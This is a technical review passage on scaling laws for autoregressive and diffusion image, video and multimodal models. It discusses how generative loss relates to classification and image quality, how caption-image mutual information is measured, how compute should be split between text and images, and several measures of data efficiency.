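The loss measures how well an image model predicts pixels. It doesn't directly measure what most people want from such a model, which is to recognise what a photograph shows or to produce a good new picture. Henighan and colleagues tested whether lower loss goes with better recognition by turning their image models into classifiers.

### The fine-tuning experiment

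*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports an experiment with models that had learned to predict 32×32 web images. A new single-layer classifier replaced each model's output layer and took as input the final activations, averaged over all pixels. The whole network was then fine-tuned, or trained further, to classify ImageNet photographs at the same resolution. For comparison, identical networks were trained on classification alone, starting from random parameters.

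Pretraining on web images helped the large models a lot but the small ones hardly at all. Large networks trained from scratch overfitted, while pretrained ones kept improving with size. The pretrained models' classification loss and error rate both fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with no sign of a constant term in the range tested. Larger pretrained models also learned to classify in fewer steps, which was not true of networks trained from scratch.

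Meanwhile, the generative loss had nearly levelled off. By the fitted curve, going from 6.3 million to 403 million parameters lowers it only from 2.42 to 2.33 nats per token, or about 4%. Henighan and colleagues inferred that much "important semantic information" lies in the last few bits above the irreducible loss. If so, further scaling may be worthwhile even when the loss is barely falling.

### What the last few bits could contain

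The generative curve includes the constant irreducible loss, which makes the contrast between the two curves look larger than it is. Without that constant, the remaining reducible loss falls by 42% over the same range of model sizes, from 0.22 to 0.13 nats per token. If the reducible loss and the classification loss are both power laws in model size, each is also a power law in the other.

A small change in loss could matter for classification because a label carries very little information compared with the whole image. The larger of these two models has a loss about 290 nats per image lower, out of roughly 7,400. An ImageNet label picks one class out of 1,000, so it carries at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Knowing the label could therefore lower the loss by at most 6.9 nats, about 0.1% of the total. The 290-nat reduction is large enough to include what a classifier needs, but it could also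 come entirely from better prediction of textures and edges, without the model learning anything about objects.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, provide evidence that networks do learn useful information late in training. They split images into components, ordered by how much of the variation between pixels each one explains. A classifier given only the top components, which explain 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy on a small version of ImageNet, while one given only the bottom components, which explain 20%, reached 55%. Networks trained to reconstruct images learned the top components first and the more useful ones last.

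The same study also found that networks with equal reconstruction error varied widely in recognition accuracy, from 50% to almost 90% on a ten-class task. These networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and their loss was a squared error. The results make the inference about the last few bits more plausible, but they don't test it on autoregressive models.

### Pretraining as a regulariser

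Henighan and colleagues also suggested a second explanation, that pretraining is a highly effective regulariser, which means it keeps a network from overfitting. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Courville and colleagues had found that this was its main role in earlier deep networks, though the evidence was less clear when training data was practically unlimited. The explanation fits the comparison with networks trained from scratch, because small networks have little capacity to overfit and gain little from pretraining, while large ones gain a lot.

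Results from iGPT, an earlier series of next-pixel models, were similar. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter model at 48×48 pixels and reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 53.2% for the same network trained from scratch. The pretrained network exceeded 53.2% after about one pass through the data, while the network trained from scratch needed 18 passes to get there. Pretraining had used the ImageNet images without their labels, so the advantage did not come from seeing more images.

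But regularisation cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also ran linear probes, in which the network stays frozen and cannot overfit the labels. As each model's generative loss fell during pretraining, its probe accuracy rose, so better prediction brought better features even at a fixed model size. The two explanations are compatible, since features learned late in pretraining could be what keeps a large network from overfitting.

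### Equal loss, different size

The fine-tuning experiment changed model size and generative loss together, so it cannot show which of them improved classification. The test of pixel prediction on ImageNet did separate the two, but it did not measure classification. In that test, models with equal loss on YFCC100M did equally well, regardless of size.

With unlimited scale, Henighan and colleagues expected this ImageNet loss to approach

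L(ImageNet) = S(ImageNet) + D_KL(ImageNet‖YFCC100M)

They could not separate the two terms, because estimating the entropy would require training on ImageNet, where their models overfitted.

In the iGPT experiments, larger models had higher probe accuracy than smaller ones at the same validation loss, so the rule that only the loss matters does not hold for recognition. Some of the fine-tuning trend may therefore come from model size itself.

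Part of the iGPT effect may arise simply because larger models give the probe more features. The small, medium and large iGPT models supply 512, 1,024 and 1,536 features per image. For the largest model, iGPT-XL, combining five layers raised the number of features from 3,072 to 15,360 and accuracy from 68.7% to 72.0%, without changing the model or its loss.

### Larger models of image patches

*Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between loss and task performance at a larger scale. Its models, called AIM, predict an image patch by patch, and their loss is the squared error on the pixel values. The models were trained on 2 billion web images with some ImageNet pictures mixed in. The team then froze each model and trained a small classifier that learns how much weight to give each patch.

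| Parameters | ImageNet, last layer | ImageNet, best layer | Average of 15 recognition tests, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.5% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| 1.2 billion | 80.6% | 82.3% | 76.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| 6.5 billion | 82.4% | 84.0% | 77.8% |

Validation loss and accuracy improved together, during training and from one model size to the next. El-Nouby and colleagues reported no sign of saturation, but the table gives some reason for doubt. Going from 2.7 to 6.5 billion parameters added only 0.2 points to the average, and 0.7 points on ImageNet with the best layer. The gain from the first increase in size is also somewhat inflated, because the smallest model trained on less than half as many patches as the others.

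DINOv2, which does not predict pixels, scored 86.4% on ImageNet and 81.9% on average with a much smaller network. It used higher-resolution images, which El-Nouby and colleagues say typically adds 1 to 1.5 points on ImageNet.

Training data also matters. AIM models trained only on ImageNet averaged 73.5% on the 15 tests, while those trained only on web images averaged 74.5%, even though their validation losses on ImageNet were similar. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the studies of language models in which changing the training data shifted the curve relating one loss to another.

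### When the loss falls and the pictures stop improving

For generated images, lower loss does not always bring better performance, even within a single family of models. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid*, trained text-to-image models with 150 million to 3 billion parameters in four versions. The tokens were either discrete VQ codes or continuous lists of numbers, and the models generated them either row by row or in random order, several at a time.

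In all four versions, validation loss fell as an approximate power law in model size. The losses changed so little that a straight line on ordinary axes would look much the same, so this is weak evidence for a power law specifically, but good evidence that loss improved steadily with size. Image quality did not always improve as well. In the version that used discrete tokens in row order, which is the closest to a language model and to the 2020 image models, two quality scores levelled off at around 1 billion parameters.

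The two scores were FID, a Fréchet distance for which lower is better, and GenEval, which checks whether a picture matches the objects, object counts, colours and positions in the prompt.

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the poor visual quality to the discrete tokeniser. It discards detail, so a model can get better at predicting the tokens without being able to restore what they leave out. Even the 3-billion-parameter models with discrete tokens could not draw an accurate Mona Lisa. The order in which tokens are generated mattered more for GenEval, especially for counting and position, probably because a random-order model can adjust the overall layout at every step.

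Fluid, the version with continuous tokens in random order, did best. Across its sizes up to 3 billion parameters, validation loss had a correlation of 0.917 with FID and −0.931 with GenEval, so it accounted for about 84% and 87% of the variation in the two scores.

| Parameters | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| 369 million | 7.23 | 0.62 |
| 665 million | 6.84 | 0.65 |
| 1.1 billion | 6.59 | 0.67 |
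| 3.1 billion | 6.41 | 0.70 |
| 10.5 billion | 6.16 | 0.69 |

FID kept improving at the largest size, but GenEval did not. With 553 prompts and four pictures for each, a difference of 0.01 is within sampling error, so the largest model is not clearly worse. Another gain of 0.03, like the previous one, would probably have been visible. Extrapolating the GenEval trend from the smaller models would have given a wrong prediction for the largest, even though the trend had fitted the smaller models well.

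Whether a lower loss gives better pictures can also depend on how many tokens the model generates. *FlexTok* (2025) describes a tokeniser that represents a picture with a variable number of tokens, up to 256. Larger autoregressive models trained on these tokens had a lower training loss, and they made much better pictures than smaller models when generating all 256 tokens. When the models generated only a few tokens, their size made no difference to picture quality. For some sizes of tokeniser, the quality of its reconstructions limited how good the generated pictures could be.

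### Easier predictions can teach less

Comparing losses is even less informative when the prediction task changes. A video model can predict the next frame fairly well by copying the last one, which requires no understanding of what the frame shows. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made copying harder by hiding parts of the earlier frames.

In a short test with a simplified model, features learned with none of the input hidden gave 31.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and features learned with part of it hidden gave 75.0%. On Something-Something, a set of clips in which people perform 174 kinds of action, the figures were 14.7% and 58.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that difficult objectives produce strong representations. They did not publish the losses for this comparison, but by their account the version that learned worse features had the easier prediction task.

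The AIM experiments partly support this. Predicting patches row by row gave 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.7% for a fixed random order, in which later patches become easier to predict. When the model filled in hidden patches instead of predicting the next one, accuracy was 77.8% with 75% of the picture hidden and 70.3% with 50% hidden.

A harder prediction task does not always improve accuracy, though. AIM models normally trained on random crops, and very small crops make neighbouring patches similar and so easy to predict. Removing all the small crops made the task harder, but accuracy fell to 63.5% because the model overfitted the 1.3 million training pictures in that experiment.

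### One curve for each task

Within one family of models and one task, performance usually changes smoothly enough with loss to be predictable. In the clearest example, Yan and colleagues predicted almost exactly the ImageNet accuracy of a next-pixel model at five times their earlier compute. The curve for one task is of little use for predicting another, however, and the same team found that classification and image completion needed different model sizes.

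Results for video show how much the choice of task matters. Li and colleagues trained their full model, NExT-Vid, on 2.4 million hours of video plus the ImageNet pictures. They compared it with models that do not learn by generating images, such as V-JEPA 2, which predicts learned features of the hidden parts of a video. All the models in the table have about 1 billion parameters, and the scores come from classifiers trained on frozen features.

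| Model | ImageNet (objects) | Kinetics-400 (everyday actions) | Something-Something (hand movements) | Diving48 (types of dive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Vid | 81.4% | 83.1% | 69.5% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 | 86.2% | 83.4% | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 84.6% | 86.6% | 75.3% | 90.1% |

NExT-Vid scores well above Toto, an earlier next-token video model of similar size, on both tests they share. It trails DINOv2 by almost 5 points at recognising objects but leads it by 19 points on Something-Something, where the answer depends on movement. DINOv2 learned from still images, so a single measure of how well it learned them could not have predicted both results. V-JEPA 2 beats NExT-Vid on all four tests, which suggests that generating the next frame is not the most effective way to learn these features at this model size.

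Even within NExT-Vid, a change that helps one task can hurt another. In short training runs, the plain generative objective reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.1% on Something-Something, which tests action recognition. The full design adds a separate module to predict the next frame's features and compares the module's output with features of the real frame. It reached 75.1% on ImageNet and 63.8% on Something-Something.

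## Models trained on text and images together

A photograph and its caption share some information, so a model should predict one more easily when given the other. Henighan and colleagues measured this overlap with the captioned-image models from their 2020 experiments. Many developers now train a single model on text and images from the start. In 2026 several teams reached different estimates of how such a model should divide its compute.

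### The information shared by a caption and a picture

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose every picture in a collection shows either a cat or a dog, equally often, and nothing else varies. Without the caption, a perfect model has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the caption always names the animal, the loss given the caption is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats.

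For a picture x and a caption y, Henighan and colleagues used the average over real pairs of

ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where p is the probability that the model assigns. The result therefore describes how much shared information the model uses, which may be less than the pair contains.

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" calculates the mutual information between images and captions from a difference in loss. For a text-to-image model, this is the loss on the images with blank captions minus the loss with the real ones. For an image-to-text model, it is the loss on the text with blank images minus the loss with the real ones. A model that has never seen a blank caption or image may predict badly just because the input is unfamiliar, which would inflate the difference. Each model was therefore first fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on an even mixture of complete and blanked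 pairs. Without this step, the mutual information came out about twice as large. Text-to-image models trained from scratch with 5% blank captions gave very similar results to the fine-tuned ones.

Models with around a billion parameters extracted about 8 nats of information about the image from an average caption. A 32×32 image has 3,072 tokens with a loss of at least 2 nats each, so the caption removes only about 0.1% of the loss on the image. Compared with the caption, 8 nats is a larger amount. The team defined infogain as

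infogain = mutual information / loss on the text

This is roughly the share of the caption's information that the model uses, and it cannot exceed 100%. The largest text-to-image models reached about 10%.

The paper also used these results to test the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words. The best image-to-text models had a loss of 2.6 nats per text token, excluding padding, or about 3.4 nats per word. Dividing the 8 nats of mutual information by 3.4 gives 2.4, so a 32×32 picture was worth two to three words to these models. This may be an overestimate, because the paper first gives the 8 nats as a result for text-to-image models, and it reports much lower mutual information for image-to-text models.

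Infogain rose with the logarithm of model size N, approximately as λ ln(N/N_c), where λ and N_c are fitted constants. Henighan and colleagues used this trend to forecast that a text-to-image model would need about 3 trillion parameters to use 20% of the caption's information, twice the share used by a model with 1 billion. At that rate, about 2.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, using all of the information would take about 10^40 parameters. They considered such an extrapolation unrealistic, and noted that much of a caption often has little to do with its picture. For image-to-text models, they judged even 20% to be far out of reach.

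The forecast of 3 trillion parameters extends the logarithmic trend to more than 4,000 times the size of the largest captioned-image model the researchers trained. They could not derive this trend for captioned images, but they did derive it for two successive passages of text. There it follows from the small scaling exponent α, because N^−α is close to 1 − α ln N when α is small. This approximation gets worse as the range of model sizes widens.

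### Competition and synergy

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, made the first large attempt to describe with a scaling law how training on two kinds of data affects a model's performance on each. The 2020 experiments had not tested this. The 2023 study covered more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data: text, code, molecules, speech, images, transcribed speech and captioned images. The models had 8 million to 30 billion parameters, and a tokeniser turned each image into 1,024 VQ codes.

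For seven pairs of these, they trained models on equal amounts of both kinds and fitted

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − S + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first term is the average loss of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind of data. S, which the team called synergy, is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure competition for the model's capacity and training, and they shrink with scale. At small scale their sum can exceed S, and the joint model then does worse than the separate ones. The point where their sum equals S is called the competition barrier.

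For speech and text, the fit predicted that passing the barrier would take the least compute with 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the average of the separate models. The prediction held well beyond the largest model in the fits, which had 6.7 billion parameters, but they tested it on only one pair, which did not include images.

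During training, the models sometimes improved on one kind of data while stalling on the other. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps while the average loss over both kinds of data kept falling. Larger models stalled less often.

### Different growth rates for text and images

A joint model has one size, which may suit one kind of data better than another. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with models trained from scratch on text and images. The models learned text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion. SigLIP 2, a frozen network already trained on images paired with text, turned each image into a list of features. The models learned to remove noise from these features, so their loss on images was a squared error.

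From IsoFLOP profiles, the team estimated separate optima for text and images:

| Model | Kind of data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Dense | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Mixture of experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The difference between the two dense models looks small at equal compute. The best amount of data grows as C^0.63 for images and C^0.53 for text, so the ratio of image data to text data grows as C^0.10 and only doubles when compute increases a thousandfold. The difference is much larger at equal model size. Dividing each exponent for tokens by the one for model size shows that the best amount of data grows as N^1.70 for images and N^1.13 for text, so this ratio grows as N^0.57.

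A model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much image data per unit of text data as a model with 1 billion, and a model with 1 trillion would need 51 times as much. A developer would have to either train on too few images or use compute on more text than is optimal.

These multiples are very sensitive to the exponents. If the model-size exponent for images were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the multiples would fall to about 6 and 13. They also require extrapolating far beyond the data, since Tong and colleagues compared their models at compute budgets of up to about 10^21 operations, far less than a trillion-parameter model would normally use.

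Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap. Many small sub-networks called experts replace part of each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the compute per token. In this experiment, each token used one in 16 of the experts. The difference between the exponents for text and images fell from 0.10 to 0.05, with N now counting only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. By the same calculation, the ratio of image to text data would grow about 5-fold by 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold by 1 trillion.

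The gap narrows almost entirely because text now needs more data, with its exponent for training tokens rising from 0.53 to 0.59, while the exponent for images hardly changes. Tong and colleagues explain that text needs more parameters than images do, and that the extra experts supply them without taking compute away from training tokens. Consistent with this, one of their larger models assigned more of its 256 experts per layer to text than to images, even though training penalised uneven use.

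Joint training did not reduce quality much at 10^21 operations. The dense joint model had a text loss of 2.59 nats per token, against 2.61 for a text-only model, and a slightly better image FID than an image-only model (39.3 against 41.5). The joint mixture-of-experts model had a slightly worse text loss than its text-only counterpart, at 2.51 against 2.48 nats per token.

### Why other estimates differ

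Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong reached nearly the opposite conclusion about text in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). They trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of documents with images. For text, the best model size grew with compute, C, as about C^0.65, and the number of tokens as C^0.35. A thousandfold increase in compute would therefore call for a model 89 times larger and 11 times as many tokens. For the mixture-of-experts models in *Beyond Language Modeling*, it would call for a model 17 times larger and 59 times as many tokens.

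Two more studies help explain the disagreement. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares models that receive images through a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder with models that receive raw pixel patches. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 runs with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. These mixture-of-experts models predict images token by token, as the 2020 models did, from a vocabulary of about 131,000 codes.

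| Study | Input for images | Image-related loss | Model-size exponent, text | Model-size exponent, image-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Features from a frozen encoder | Squared error on image features | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Features from a frozen encoder | Squared error on image features | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | Features from a pretrained encoder | Text that accompanies images | 0.42 | 0.46 |
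| Chen and colleagues, without encoder | Patches of pixels | Text that accompanies images | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Wu and colleagues | Patches of pixels | Text that accompanies images | about 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Discrete codes | Image codes and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In each case, the exponent for data is one minus the exponent for model size. Chen and colleagues measured model size as operations per token, which is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters.

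The studies differ most basically in what their image-related loss measures. In the two studies with Tencent researchers, the loss covers only text tokens, so their "multimodal" exponents describe how well a model predicts the words that accompany a picture, not the picture itself. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, the image exponent describes image generation. Exponents of 0.37 for one task and 0.65 for the other could therefore both be correct.

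The encoder accounts for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues kept the training data and the family of language models the same, and found that removing the encoder raised the image-related exponent from 0.46 to 0.57. The middle 80% of their resampled estimates ran from 0.458 to 0.472 with the encoder and from 0.546 to 0.595 without it, so the difference is clear. The text exponent barely changed. Without an encoder, the language model has to learn to process images itself, which takes capacity. Tong and colleagues used a frozen encoder that had already learned much of this processing before their training began.

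An encoder's advantage may also fade with scale. Models without an encoder had a higher loss throughout the tested range, but their loss fell faster, and Chen and colleagues project that the two kinds will have equal loss at about 6 × 10^21 operations. They expect the crossover early for science questions with simple diagrams and much later for captions and for reading text in pictures. The projection assumes that the encoder stays the same size while the rest of the model grows.

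Neither the encoder nor the image-related loss can explain the disagreement about text, and the images themselves are an unlikely cause. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models, giving one model pictures and the other blank padding of the same length. The model-size exponent for text was 0.649 with pictures and 0.645 without.

The procedure is the more likely cause. Both studies by Wu and colleagues leave embeddings out of the parameter count, which Pearce and Song found raises exponents when models are small. Both studies also use the training loss from partway through a single long run for each model size. For ordinary text models, Porian and colleagues got an exponent near 0.5 only after correcting the parameter count and tuning the training settings. The curve-fitting method matters too. In *More Than Seeing*, using the lower boundary of the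 training curves instead of IsoFLOP profiles gave 0.578 from the same runs. The text exponents from the other studies in the table are all between 0.41 and 0.50, so 0.65 is probably too high.

The low exponent that Tong and colleagues found for images is harder to explain. Diffusion alone does not explain it convincingly, because the image diffusion studies by Chickering and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues found a nearly even split. With next-token prediction, Khandelwal and colleagues also found an even split, and Aghajanyan and colleagues' fits for VQ codes imply one, with an exponent of 0.50. On these estimates, the best ratio of image to text data would hardly change with model size.

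The even split found by Khandelwal and colleagues relies on the assumption that compute is proportional to the total number of parameters, including inactive experts and embeddings. Embeddings for some 266,000 possible tokens probably make up nearly half of their smallest model, so the assumption is rough for the smallest models. The forecast that image data must grow 14-fold or 51-fold relative to text is so far based on one team's diffusion models and one image encoder.

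### Whether each kind of data helps the other

Text appears to help with images more than images help with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, varied one kind of data at a time in models with 2.3 billion parameters. With image data fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text made the models steadily better at answering questions about images and at generating them. The added text even lowered the loss on images generated without a prompt. Adding data for image understanding, in which the model predicts text from an image, helped generation but slightly hurt language. Training on image generation neither helped nor hurt language and image understanding.

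The added text was in addition to the image data, so the model with the most text trained on five times as many tokens as the one with none. More text helped, but the experiment does not show that text is a better use of the same compute than more images.

Khandelwal and colleagues found a different result for generation. In their law, each kind of data changes the effective amount of the others. For a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, their coefficients imply that the images cancel the benefit of about 5% of the text, and that the image tokens have the effect of only about 59 billion. When they separated the two image tasks, text helped image understanding and hurt image generation.

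Differences in the networks could account for this. The models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* process text and image tokens in partly separate layers, which reduced competition in the paper's experiments, and they mostly use diffusion for images. The models of Khandelwal and colleagues use the same experts for text and images, and represent images as discrete codes.

The harm to language performance may come from the captions rather than the images. Tong and colleagues found that adding video without any text kept the loss on ordinary text equal to a text-only model's or slightly lower, while adding captioned images raised it. Captions differ in style from most web text, and the kinds of caption that differed most caused the most harm.

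In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, adding documents with images increased the number of training tokens by 30%, but the joint model needed only about 17% more compute than a text-only model to reach the same text loss. This saving probably came from the words in those documents, since replacing the pictures with blank padding in *More Than Seeing* left the text loss unchanged. Training with pictures did improve the largest model's performance on navigation, localisation and planning tasks posed entirely in words, while its average scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

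The comparison with blank padding also gives a modern counterpart to infogain for models that read pictures. Wu and colleagues measured how much higher the loss on accompanying text was for the models without pictures. At the model sizes with the lowest loss, the difference grew from 3.4% to 8.1% as compute (C) rose 24-fold, approximately in proportion to C^0.26. The 2020 fit was logarithmic in model size, but a logarithm and a power law are hard to tell apart over such a short range.

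Models can learn some things only from examples that contain both kinds of data. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small classifiers on pictures and recordings of digits. Part of the task was to add a digit shown in a picture to one spoken in a recording and give the last digit of the sum. Unpaired pictures and recordings helped the model recognise the digits, but no amount of them lowered the loss on the sum. That loss did not start to fall until the model had about 2,900 pairs, and often many more. A smooth power law fitted to the total loss would not show this delay.

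## What the laws imply about data efficiency

Researchers use the phrase "data efficiency" for at least four different quantities:

- Sample efficiency is how low a loss a model reaches after a given number of training tokens. It compares models trained on the same kind of data.
- The data exponent is the power at which the loss falls as the dataset grows, when model size is not the limit.
- Tokens per parameter is the ratio of training data to model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget.
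- Learnable structure is the amount of information a model absorbs from the data, as opposed to detail that it cannot predict.

The same type of data can rank high on one measure of data efficiency and low on another. In the fits below, text has a lower data exponent than images or video, so adding text lowers the loss more slowly. Yet text models need the fewest tokens per parameter, and text has the most learnable structure per token.

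### Larger models need fewer samples

On every kind of data they studied, Henighan and colleagues found that larger models reached any given loss in fewer training steps. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to text gives an idea of the size of this effect. With its published constants, it is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + (4.91 × 10⁷ / N)^0.339 + (1.49 × 10⁹ / D)^0.285

Solving for D gives the number of tokens that a model of each size needs to reach a loss of 2.5 nats per token:

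| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 billion | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| 10 billion | 6.9 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| 100 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 billion | Unlimited |

The figures are illustrative, since Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the constants. A larger model can save data but requires more compute. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters cuts the tokens needed by 72% but nearly triples the compute. The next tenfold increase in size saves much less data, and a model of any size needs at least 3.1 billion tokens.

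The 2020 experiments on small images showed a similar limit. Larger models came closer to L(D), the lowest loss that a dataset of D tokens allows, but none went below it. A large enough model with a perfect optimiser would reach L(D) in one pass over the data. Henighan and colleagues saw the same pattern for text, though their L(D) for text was approximate because it came from models trained on slightly different data with half the context length.

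The gap between a learning curve and L(D) is also the most that further passes through the same data could reduce the loss. If larger models keep closing this gap, repeating data should help them less and less. Henighan and colleagues suggested that the benefit of a second pass would eventually disappear, but did not test this.

### What the number of tokens per parameter measures

The best-known comparison between kinds of data is the number of tokens per parameter at the compute-optimal point.

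| Models | What one token covers | Best tokens per parameter | Uncompressed bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About four characters | About 20 | About 80 |
| Image diffusion, 512×512 pixels | A patch of 16×16 pixels | About 200 | About 150,000 |
| Raw pixels, 32×32 images | One pixel | Over 400 | Over 1,200 |

Which image models need the most data per parameter depends on how the data is counted. Raw-pixel models appear to need the most data when it is counted in tokens. When it is counted in uncompressed bytes, the diffusion models of Chickering and colleagues use more than a hundred times as much per parameter as the pixel models of Yan and colleagues. The order reverses again when it is counted in images, with about 0.2 images per parameter for diffusion and 0.4 for raw pixels. None of these units is neutral, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information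 and a larger picture contains more detail.

For text, the results of Limisiewicz and colleagues favour measuring data in bytes rather than tokens. They found that the best number of training bytes scales with the number of bytes per token to the power 0.479. This is close to 0.5, the exponent at which the best number of bytes per parameter would be the same for every tokeniser. Tokens would be the natural unit if the exponent were 1.

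A high ratio of tokens to parameters also exaggerates the difference in data. For a fixed compute budget, a ratio ten times higher means only 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as many tokens, with a model 3.2 times smaller. At 10^22 operations, the rules above give a text model with 9.1 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, and an image diffusion model with 2.9 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

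The ratio also depends on image resolution. Chickering and colleagues repeated their analysis at four resolutions, using models of 120 to 500 million parameters. The last column applies their ratios to a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Image width (pixels) | Tokens per image | Best tokens per parameter | Images for 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 165 | 645 million |
| 384 | 576 | 202 | 351 million |
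| 512 | 1,024 | 235 | 229 million |
| 768 | 2,304 | 247 | 107 million |

At the highest resolution, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is 50% higher than at the lowest, but the model needs only a sixth as many images. The models were too small for a clean fit, so the team assumed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than the exact ratios.

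Even for a given model and dataset, the best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on how the model is judged. When Chickering and colleagues judged their models by FID, the best amount of data grew much faster with compute than the best model size. When they used CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, the best model size grew faster. Classifying photographs from the model's internal features required far fewer tokens per parameter than generating good pictures. The best ratio for classification rose with compute, however, and they estimate that it equals the best ratio for generation at about 5 × 10^22 operations and 6 billion parameters.

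### Separating structure from noise

A high loss can mean that a model still has a lot to learn, or that the data is unpredictable. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the two. Imagine sending a dataset to someone by first sending a program that predicts it, and then the extra information needed to correct the program's predictions. A longer program may predict better and so leave less to correct. With X as the data and |P| as the length of program P in bits, the best program minimises

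|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

among programs that run within a time limit. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of its learnable structure. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the noise that remains for an observer with that much compute.

Cellular automata illustrate the difference between structure and noise. A cellular automaton here is a row of black and white cells, and at each step a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic and the models learned it quickly, so the data had little structure and little noise. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so the data was almost entirely noise. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which indicated a lot of structure.

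All three rules are short and deterministic. An observer with unlimited compute could apply rule 30 step by step and find no noise. Noise in this sense therefore depends on the observer's compute as well as on the data.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. The simpler of their two methods adds up the gap between the current loss and the final loss over the whole of training. On a plot, this is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The area is small both for data that a model learns at once and for data it can never learn.

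The more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between the two networks. The area method usually gives values several times higher, but both methods rank datasets similarly.

In one experiment, the team measured the structure in 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using models with up to 160 million parameters and 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the most structure and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise to the models, mostly the exact values of individual pixels. Structure was also a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess, so images differ in how little structure they have.

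A second chess experiment shows that a lower loss does not always mean a model has learned more. One set of models read the moves of each game and then the final board, and another read the final board first. Predicting the moves from the board is harder, and the board-first models had a higher loss, but they learned more structure. After fine-tuning, the board-first model solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first model and was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

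### Ranking a trillion tokens

The area method needs only a learning curve, so Finzi and colleagues could apply it to published scaling laws. They used the 2020 fits for images and video and the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for text. For a very large model, the loss after u tokens is E + (D₀/u)^β, where E is the irreducible loss and D₀ and β are fitted constants. The area above the final loss after D tokens is then

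S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

With a budget of 10^25 operations and a trillion tokens of each kind of data, text had the most structure and images the least. VQ codes had considerably more structure than raw pixels. Video had less than still images at the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much. The following values come from putting the team's constants into the formula, which assumes unlimited compute. They give the same ranking.

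| Data | Data exponent β | Structure (nats per token) | Noise (nats per token) | Structure as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.29 | 0.062 | 1.85 | 3.3% |
| 64×64 images, 32×32 VQ codes | 0.56 | 0.0096 | 3.33 | 0.29% |
| 64×64 images, 16×16 VQ codes | 0.44 | 0.0095 | 4.24 | 0.22% |
| Video, 16×16 VQ codes per frame | 0.72 | 0.0052 | 1.15 | 0.45% |
| 32×32 images, pixels | 0.40 | 0.0035 | 2.31 | 0.15% |
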